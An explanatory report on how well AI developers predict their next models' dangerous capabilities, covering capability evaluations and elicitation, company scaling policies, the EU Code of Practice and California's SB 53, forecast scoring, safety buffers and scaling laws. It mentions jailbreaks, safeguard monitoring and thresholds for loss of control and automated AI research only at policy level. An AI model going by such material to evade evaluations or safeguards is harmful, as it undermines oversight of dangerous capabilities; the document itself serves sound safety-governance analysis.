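# How Well AI Developers Predict Their Own Next Models' Dangerous Capabilities

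## What does it mean to predict a dangerous capability?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new ones for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to very large harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or automating AI research. The companies have also published rules that tie safeguards to the test results. But a developer can only test a model that already exists, and safeguards take time to build, so the rules depend on predictions about future models, whether or not anyone writes them down as predictions.

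### How a model gets its abilities, and how developers look for them

In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other data through a neural network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful. In post-training, the developer refines the model by training it further on chosen examples and using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Engineers then add scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work through a long task.

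Abilities can appear at any of these stages. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before answering, rather than from size alone. This makes prediction harder, because a developer may know exactly how large its next pre-training run will be and still not know what the later stages will add.

A capability test is a set of tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity. For example, testers ask a model about laboratory procedures relevant to pathogens, or have it break into a practice network, and infer from the results whether it could cause real harm. The score depends partly on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and extra training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024)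 reports that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the examples of a common memory bug in one benchmark. With different scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts.

The two researchers conclude from such results that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they drew out the model's best performance.

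### Why lead time matters

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who want to create a biological or chemical threat. These published policies are called scaling policies, and the main ones are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Developers report their tests and safety decisions in a system card released with the model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published periodic Risk Reports, which assess the catastrophic risk from its models as a group.

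Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Anthropic's original 2023 policy, since rewritten, went further. As the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development as well as deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under rules like these, a developer surprised by a model's capabilities has to either hold back the finished model or release it with whatever safeguards it can improvise.

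Few hard figures exist on how long safeguards take to build, but the policy log of Anthropic (2026) gives some idea. In October 2024, thirteen months after publishing its first policy, the company was still building the deployment safeguards for its next level. The plan included filters that read prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring behind them, vetting for users who need exemptions, and a procedure for patching jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Some of these safeguards depend on people, who need practice. OpenAI put early versions of its biology safeguards on models that were still below High, and used the experience to fix problems in its human review. A company that learns in the week before release that its model has crossed a threshold has no time for this practice.

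### Four kinds of statement

People in this field use "prediction" to mean at least four different things, and scoring one as if it were another causes a lot of confusion.

A numerical forecast attaches a probability or a value to an outcome that anyone can later check. For example, a developer might give a 70% chance that its next model will solve more than half the tasks in a named test. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* proposes a formal version. A regulator describes a new set of tests to a developer, prevents the developer from running them, asks for a yes or no on each task, and compares the answers with what the model does. A developer who is right about half the time does not understand its model well. Chan also suggests comparing the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and training compute. If the developer cannot beat them,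 its inside knowledge adds little to its predictions. This exercise is easier than the problem scaling policies pose, because the model already exists.

A developer may warn that a coming model will or may cross a capability threshold. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, "We expect that upcoming AI models will reach 'High' levels of capability". The statement doesn't specify a model, date or probability. Such a warning can come true but is very hard to prove false, because if the next model falls short, a later one could still reach the threshold.

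A planning assumption is a decision about how to act. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that, for cyberattack abilities, it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". A developer can prepare for that level without predicting that every new model will reach it.

Such a decision does reveal a little about how likely the developer thought the capability was. The US National Weather Service's *Glossary of Forecast Verification Metrics* includes a simple model with a cost *C* for taking precautions and a loss *L* for failing to take them when the event occurs. Precautions cost *C* whether or not the event occurs, while going without them costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of the event. Precautions are therefore worth taking whenever *p* is greater than *C/L*. If a miss costs twenty times as much as the safeguards, a developer should build them at any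 probability above 5%. An outsider who knows only that the developer made the assumption can conclude, at most, that the developer did not think the chance negligible.

Some predictions are implicit in the testing procedure. A safety buffer is the margin between the test result that raises an alarm and the dangerous level, and choosing its size requires guessing how far capabilities will rise before the next test. Anthropic's first policy included a "6x scaling buffer", meaning that tests should raise the alarm early enough for scale to increase sixfold before a model became dangerous. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques were not "capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities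 were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

That reassurance is also a prediction, because the buffer depends on capabilities improving smoothly. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways the buffer could fail. The gap between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be narrower than testers assumed, so that a model crosses it between two scheduled tests. Or the dangerous capability may appear at the same time as its warning sign, for example because one improvement in training produces both.

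A single sentence can mix these kinds. In its statement about cyberattack, OpenAI first says it expects coming models to "continue on this trajectory", then states its planning assumption. Scoring the whole sentence as a forecast that every new model will be High would mean grading OpenAI on a claim it did not make.

### Misses, false alarms and the Brier score

Weather forecasters have long checked their own forecasts, and their terms are also useful for predictions of dangerous capabilities. *Forecast verification*, an online meteorology guide, sorts yes-or-no forecasts into four categories. A hit is an event that the forecaster predicted and that happened. A miss is an event that happened although the forecaster had said it would not. A false alarm is a predicted event that did not happen, and a correct negative is an event that the forecaster correctly said would not happen. For dangerous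 capabilities, a miss is a model that crosses a threshold its developer had said or assumed it would stay below.

Lead time is the time between a prediction and the event it predicts. The National Weather Service averages it over hits only, since a missed event has no warning to measure from. A correct warning two weeks before release counts as a hit but helps little if the safeguards take six months. Similarly, *Forecast verification* notes that a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always correct but hardly worth having. Conversely, when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often and accepting the false alarms. Chan sees a similar imbalance in AI, where underestimating a model may harm society more than overestimating it.

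A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so one forecast is not enough to assess it.

The Brier score puts a number on a set of probability forecasts. For each forecast, take the gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, then average over all *N* forecasts:

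$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Suppose a developer makes five forecasts, each about whether some future model will cross a threshold (the numbers are invented):

| Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
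| 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 0.81 |

The squared gaps add up to 1.11, so the score is 0.222. That is barely better than the 0.25 that anyone could get, without knowing anything, by answering 0.5 every time. Yet the same record looks respectable when the forecasts are scored as yes or no. If forecasts above 0.5 count as "yes", the developer was right four times out of five, with two hits, two correct negatives, one miss and no false alarms.

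One confident miss, the forecast of 0.1 for the last model, contributes 0.81 of the 1.11 total squared error, or nearly three-quarters. The other four forecasts average 0.075. Because squaring penalizes misplaced confidence heavily, a forecast of 0.3 instead of 0.1 for that model would have lowered the overall score from 0.222 to 0.158.

This miss is too little evidence to conclude that the developer forecasts badly. If the two events given a 10% chance were independent, there was a 19% chance that at least one would happen, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss like this about one time in five. A developer trains only a few frontier models a year, whereas the meteorologists' worked example uses 365 daily rain forecasts, and they still advise putting error bounds on the results, especially for rare events.

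### When the verdict is "cannot rule out"

The Brier score needs an outcome of 1 or 0. A rain gauge supplies one. Tests for dangerous capabilities often do not.

A developer can rule out a dangerous capability if the model fails a test that any model with that capability would pass. As models improve, they start to pass such tests, and the developer can no longer conclude that they are below the threshold. Passing doesn't prove that a model has the capability, since a model that answers written virology questions well may still be unable to guide a novice through the laboratory work. The developer can then say only that it cannot rule the capability out. Bengio and colleagues report that multiple companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 for this reason. In 2026, OpenAI also concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities, the level above High.

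Precautionary classification means treating a model as having crossed a threshold because the developer cannot show that it has not. In *Risky Business*, the security organisation NTI praised OpenAI for classifying its ChatGPT Agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk". This is easy to defend as a safety decision, because precautions can be worthwhile even when harm is unlikely. But the classification does not establish whether the model actually crossed the threshold, so a prediction that it would cannot yet be judged right or wrong.

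How an ambiguous test result is counted can determine whether a developer shows any forecasting skill. In the invented example, suppose testers could neither demonstrate nor rule out the second crossing, which had a forecast of 0.6. Counting it as a crossing gives the score of 0.222, and leaving it out gives about 0.238. Counting it as no crossing gives 0.262, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 every time.

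One could instead forecast whether the company will classify its next model as High. That question has a clear answer, but the company decides it, so a cautious company that predicts a High classification can make its prediction come true. An attack after release might prove that the model had the dangerous capability, but when safeguards are in place to prevent attacks, their absence is only weak evidence that it didn't.

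Developers also cannot always say beforehand what would count as crossing a threshold. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed one. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

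How often have developers' statements about their next models matched what later testing and use showed? Did their warnings come early enough to act on?

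## What do safety policies and laws require developers to predict?

Anthropic published the first scaling policy in September 2023. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and notes that California, New York and the European Union based their AI laws on these frameworks. Few of these policies and laws require a written forecast, and the most explicit requirement comes from the EU.

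### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a full round of tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and after every three months of post-training improvements. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. It has grown fourfold if a new model performs as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have with four times the training computation, whether the increase came from more chips or better algorithms.

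The three-month rule lasted about a year. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and complained that the short interval led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Version 2.0 of the policy, published that month, kept the fourfold step but extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold safety buffer and a rule about spending 1% of compute on elicitation.

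Anthropic replaced the buffer with a requirement to make forecasts. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), the company had to make "informal forecasts" of how likely further training and elicitation were to improve the test results before the next full round. According to a footnote, these had to include estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would perform on the same tasks when the next round began. Anyone with both sets of results could check the second estimate, for example a forecast that a model solving 30% of a task set would solve about half of it six months later. Anthropic said that it aimed to improve these forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that it could not yet rely on them.

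To keep its existing safeguards, the company had to show, with the forecasts as support, that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible post-training techniques. That wording excludes surprising advances in post-training, which are one of the more plausible ways for a developer to be caught unprepared. Under the policy, the company was also supposed to leave some headroom in case someone fine-tuned or stole a model in the months after testing, though it wrote that such effects were very difficult to estimate.

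Few people would have seen the forecasts. The test findings went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. If they decided to deploy the model, they shared the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company. The company promised to publish key materials with sensitive information removed. The testing rules didn't require anyone to compare a forecast with the later result.

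In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, removing the forecasting clause and the fourfold step. The company said it could not specify far in advance which tests would settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months containing an argument about the overall level of risk. Each report includes a section titled "Looking forward", which covers "our plans for continuing to monitor and mitigate the relevant risks". A Risk Report could meet this requirement without predicting what the next model will be able to do.

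Another part reviews past Risk Reports. It has to cover changes in safeguards, decisions to use new models inside the company, and missed goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic's public list of planned safety work. It does not have to cover whether earlier expectations about capabilities came true. The omission is a little odd, because Anthropic promises in the same policy to "openly grade our progress" against the Roadmap, and it could grade its expectations about capabilities the same way.

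Anthropic had made four smaller revisions by July 2026, when version 3.4 took effect. Under that version, it must also publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These triggers depend on the company's judgement, whereas the old one was a number, though one that was hard to measure.

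### Thresholds that changed along the way

A forecast that a model will cross a threshold can only be checked if the threshold stays put. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed repeatedly:

| Version | Date | What counted as crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold: a model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; causing dramatic acceleration in effective scaling |
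| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly of progress in overall AI capabilities and not of researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation |

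By March 2026, Anthropic's policy no longer contained a threshold for models that could do an entry-level researcher's job. The capability could still be tested, but the company no longer had to publish a verdict that could be compared with a prediction made in January that its next model would have it.

The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons also changed. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, it has covered models that could substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists in making weapons whose consequences could be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold requires less severe harm but seems to require a greater contribution from the model, so a forecast that a model would or would not cross the old threshold does not establish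 whether it would cross the new one.

Among Anthropic's current thresholds, the one on AI research, as worded in July 2026, comes closest to requiring a forecast. Its acceleration test applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of it. The word "expect" allows Anthropic to act before the doubling shows up in data, which is sensible if the aim is to have safeguards ready. But the policy sets no probability at which the doubling counts as expected, and no period over which it should occur.

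The comparison is also hard to make. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three model generations, and twice as fast as the company would expect without such help. Nobody can observe that second rate, because AI systems are already helping. In version 3.4, Anthropic also settled a dispute by deciding that level progress would not count, even if it would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

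The policy also requires Anthropic to predict other companies' next models, about which it has much less information than about its own. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has, or will imminently have, a model past the AI research threshold and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It warns that it will often know too little to tell whether a competitor will soon have one, and in that case the promise does not apply.

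### How much warning a buffer gives

Anthropic no longer uses its fourfold step or its sixfold buffer, but they remain the clearest attempt by a developer to turn lead time into numbers, and the arithmetic shows what any replacement has to achieve. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, the number of months it takes to grow by a factor *k* is

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

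At tenfold growth a year, a fourfold step takes about seven months. Anthropic's July 2026 policy uses a slightly lower figure as an illustration, with effective compute growing ninefold in a year if computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two such years into one, giving 81-fold growth. The twofold step in this table comes from a sample policy by the AI evaluation organisation METR, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which suggests it as one possible trigger for lighter tests during development.

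| Growth in effective compute per year | Months to grow twofold | Fourfold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 7.2 | 9.3 |
| 81-fold | 1.9 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

If effective compute grew smoothly by tenfold a year, the fourfold rule would rarely have triggered new tests. At that rate, compute grows only 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, so scheduled tests would have come due first. The fourfold rule covered faster growth and sudden jumps.

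The worst case for the buffer is a model that only just fails to set off the alarm. If its effective compute is 1, the dangerous level is 6. The next test comes at 4 and sets off the alarm, but at tenfold growth a year, compute would grow the remaining 1.5-fold to the dangerous level in 2.1 months. Testing also has to fit into this time, and under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy it should take no more than about a month. The company would then have roughly five weeks to put its safeguards in place, when in fact it had not been able to finish them in thirteen months.

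So a sixfold buffer could stop a model from crossing the line unnoticed, but it could not provide much lead time. If safeguards take *T* months to build, the buffer *B* has to cover the growth between two tests and the growth during construction:

$$B \geq k \times g^{T/12}$$

With fourfold steps and tenfold annual growth, six months of lead time requires a buffer of about 13-fold, and a full year requires 40-fold. At 81-fold annual growth, six months requires 36-fold. A developer with a buffer that wide would flag models far below the dangerous level, so it would have to accept many false alarms or start building safeguards long before it had evidence of danger.

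Now suppose one release jumps further than a step. The last tested model was at 1, and the company trains its successor to 10, testing it only when training is finished. The new model passes the alarm early in training and the dangerous level at 6. By the first test, it is at 1.7 times the dangerous level, so the company has no lead time.

Testing during the training run solves part of this problem. A test at 4 would set off the alarm before the model reached 6, and Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training. It also allowed its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a smaller step than fourfold for the next stretch of training if a model came out just below a threshold. But effective compute, as the policy defined it, covers only the pre-trained model. If pre-training stops at 4 and post-training then adds as much ability as another threefold increase would have, the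 finished model is equivalent to 12, twice the dangerous level, but its measured effective compute is still 4. Anthropic knew about this gap and counted post-training in calendar months because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect. The unmeasured part was growing, since improvements during 2025 came increasingly from post-training.

The same arithmetic applies to the intervals between Risk Reports. At tenfold growth, effective compute rises between 1.8-fold and 3.2-fold from one report to the next, and at 81-fold growth it rises between threefold and ninefold. A report may also describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. At 81-fold growth, the scheduled reports would therefore be of little use as warnings, and warning would depend on the extra analyses for individual models.

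### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI began by making its Preparedness team responsible for "evaluations, monitoring, and forecasting of risks" in its December 2023 draft framework. The team was to report regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises on safeguards, and to suggest changes that would help the company plan ahead.

In the April 2025 version, OpenAI uses forecasts mainly to decide when to test models and add safeguards. If its forecasts and threat models suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will pick a checkpoint to test during development. If a model "appears likely to cross a capability threshold", work on safeguards starts before any formal decision. Models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability" need additional safeguards while still in development. Taken literally, that last rule means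 a forecast alone can oblige OpenAI to change how it handles a model in training.

None of these clauses specifies who makes the forecast, how far ahead it looks, or what probability is high enough. If "appears likely" means more than 50%, precautions would start late for a company that considers missing a dangerous capability much worse than taking unnecessary precautions. OpenAI's later planning assumption for cyberattack is more cautious because it requires only a possibility.

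OpenAI ties its tests to releases and sets no interval in months or compute. Its framework covers any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address, as well as minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". OpenAI can apply the second rule only if it already had some expectation of the update's abilities, but the framework does not require it to record one.

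In the same revision, OpenAI removed the levels "low" and "medium", dropped persuasion from the framework, and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. It also split up the old category of model autonomy, and one part, AI self-improvement, now has its own thresholds. A model reaches Critical in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it helps produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, compressed to four weeks. The second test is fairly concrete, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, because the acceleration will have gone on for months before the result is clear.

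Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. In that case, the framework requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the rival's release, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and stay more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic's promise about competitors, this rule depends on a release that has already happened, so OpenAI can apply it without predicting what anyone else will build.

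Google DeepMind's framework relies on early-warning tests with alert thresholds, which are test results that call for a response plan. Setting an alert threshold involves guessing how far capabilities can rise between tests, as Anthropic's buffer also does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that in version 2.0 of the framework, the company said appropriate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, would review and approve the plan. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists frameworks from Meta and xAI from the same summer.

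### The EU asks for a date

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. The duties have applied since August 2025 and been enforceable since August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

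The Code's safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires each signatory to divide risks into tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. The signatory must also give "estimates of timelines" for when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. These estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys and on work with other companies. The signatory must include its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

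This duty requires developers to forecast the right event, and none of the three companies' own policies contains anything as specific. How informative the forecasts are depends on the form a company chooses. "One to three years" is an acceptable answer, and it would be wrong only if the model arrived outside that range. METR's model policy has a better format, with blanks for the probability of passing the current tier within a certain number of months and for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the date.

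Suppose a company fills in 4, 10 and 24 months for cyberattack (invented numbers), and a model passes the tier after three. That is a surprise, but even a well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised this early about one time in ten. One company would take years to build a record. But the Code names four risks that every signatory has to divide into tiers: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Six signatories would produce 24 estimates, and new ones whenever they revised their frameworks. That would be enough to start looking for a general tendency to predict too early or too late, although six companies facing the same advances in AI would tend to make the same mistakes.

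The company also defines its own tiers, which affects how hard the prediction is. Broad tiers produce few events to predict, and a company that classifies models as a precaution partly controls when those events occur.

Under the Code, the report that accompanies a model also describes the techniques the signatory intends to use over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ in capabilities and tendencies. It lists foreseeable conditions under which the signatory's argument for safety would no longer hold. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the signatory must add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose tests had underestimated its last two models would therefore have grounds to widen the margin for the third. Among all these policies and laws, this is the closest to a rule that developers should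 consider past mistakes when deciding how cautious to be. However, historical accuracy appears only as an example in brackets, and the Code does not require anyone to keep a record of it.

The public may never see the estimates. Signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to their frameworks within five business days of confirming them, while the public gets summaries "as necessary". OpenAI published its summary under the Code, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It describes three tiers each for cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, and it calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation exploratory. It gives no date, range or probability for reaching the next tier. OpenAI may well have given the AI Office an estimate, but outsiders cannot tell from this document whether it was a full probability distribution or a vague range.

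It is also unclear whether anyone in Brussels will score the estimates. When the Code came out, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They asked for a dedicated foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. The Code also treats what companies submit about future developments as subject to change, so a wrong estimate is not in itself a breach. This is probably wise, because companies penalized for wrong dates would submit the widest ranges they could. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories set up to apply the Code consistently, which would be a natural place for the European Commission to work on a common format.

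### California asks for documents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires less than the EU Code. When SB 53 was still a bill, Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* called it an even lighter version of the Code, under which large developers would publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most critical incidents to the state. Under the enacted law, OpenAI publishes transparency reports on its models and explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks in the same document it uses for the EU. Neither account mentions an estimate of when a future model will become dangerous. The advantage of California's law is that developers' frameworks are public, so if a developer chooses to include a forecast, anyone can read it and check it later.

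### Who must predict what

| Rule | What the developer must predict | How precisely | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to February 2026) | Results on the same tests at the next round; improvements in elicitation | Informal estimates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if deployment goes ahead |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Whether AI progress will double through automation; whether rivals will soon have comparable models | No probability or date | Public Risk Report with redactions; at least 200 employees see the full text |
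| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Whether a model is likely to cross a threshold or reach Critical | No probability or date | No rule on sharing forecasts; the public sees test results and the reasons for deployment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | How far capabilities could rise after an alert | Implicit in the alert threshold | Internal councils review the response plan |
| EU Code of Practice | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far; how future models may differ | Time range or probability distribution, with reasons | AI Office in full; public summary as necessary |
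| California's SB 53 | No date or estimate for future models | Not applicable | The public sees the framework and reports |

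## How much can be calculated before a model is trained?

To plan safeguards, a developer has to predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Developers can calculate the model's loss fairly easily from the proposed training run. Its abilities are much harder to predict, and the best methods mostly work on ordinary benchmarks, for models that resemble earlier ones.

### From compute to loss

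A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always assigned the right token a probability of 0.90 would have a loss of 0.105. With a probability of 0.97, the loss would be 0.030.

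Loss falls along a smooth curve as training compute grows. The formula for this curve is called a scaling law, and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses this version:

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

*C* is the training compute and *L(C)* is the final loss. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest of the loss is the reducible part, which shrinks as compute grows. The constant *a* sets its size, and *b*, a negative number, determines how fast it shrinks. If *b* were −0.05 (an invented value), ten times more compute would multiply the reducible part by 0.89, and 10,000 times more would multiply it by 0.63. To make a forecast, a developer trains several small models in the same way, fits *a*, *b* and *c* to their losses, and puts the planned run's compute into the formula.

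OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It made the prediction shortly after the big run started and used no partial results from it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, and the result fell almost exactly on the predicted curve. The main purpose was engineering. A company cannot afford to repeat a run of that size to tune its settings, so it wants the run to behave as the small ones did.

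OpenAI also predicted something closer to an ability: how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. It used a similar formula:

$$-\mathbb{E}_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

The left side is the negative logarithm of the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over a set of problems *P*, and *α* and *k* are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, whose results OpenAI published as a graph. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

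The method only covers problems that every model in the comparison, including the smallest, solves at least once in a large number of attempts. If a small model never succeeds, its pass rate is zero, the logarithm is undefined, and there is no curve to extend. This restriction matters a lot for dangerous capabilities because a capability threshold usually concerns things that current models cannot do at all.

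OpenAI said that some capabilities remained hard to predict, and gave the Hindsight Neglect task as an example. The task tests whether a model can judge a bet by the odds at the time and ignore how it turned out. It came from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and accuracy had been falling with model size. Extending that trend would have predicted a poor score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 reversed it. OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and hoped that other developers would do the same. Its current scaling policy doesn't call for a probability or a date.

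### From loss to abilities

Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.97 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.97 lifts success on a whole 20-step task from 12% to 54%. Small errors in forecasting the accuracy per step therefore become large errors in forecasting success on the task. If a developer predicts an accuracy of 0.97 and is off by up to one percentage point, the actual success rate could be anywhere from 44% to 67%.

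In practice the developer does not know the accuracy per step either, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Most tokens have nothing to do with, say, finding a flaw in a network protocol, so a model could get much better at that with little change in its average loss.

Scores on multiple-choice tests, which are common in biology evaluations, are also hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces this to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Loss depends on the probability of the right answer, but the score depends on whether the right answer is more probable than every wrong one. For example, a larger model might raise the right option from 0.30 to 0.40 while raising one wrong option from 0.25 to 0.45. Its loss on the question would fall, but its answer would change from right to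 wrong.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on three-digit arithmetic over several orders of magnitude of compute, until scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google's LaMDA made the same jump only at 68 billion, so the size at which an ability appeared in one family of models was a poor guide to when it would appear in another.

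"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also describes a case where developers misread a failure. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different architecture. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with about eight times the compute and without such a redesign. GPT-3's developers had blamed its design for a problem that more scale could fix, which is an easy mistake to make when every model so far has scored at chance.

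Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the models. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities" while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. In the 20-step task, all-or-nothing scoring makes the model seem to leap from failure to success, even though its accuracy per step rises gradually throughout. When Schaeffer's team plotted the same results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves, though *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that the team allowed for some genuine jumps.

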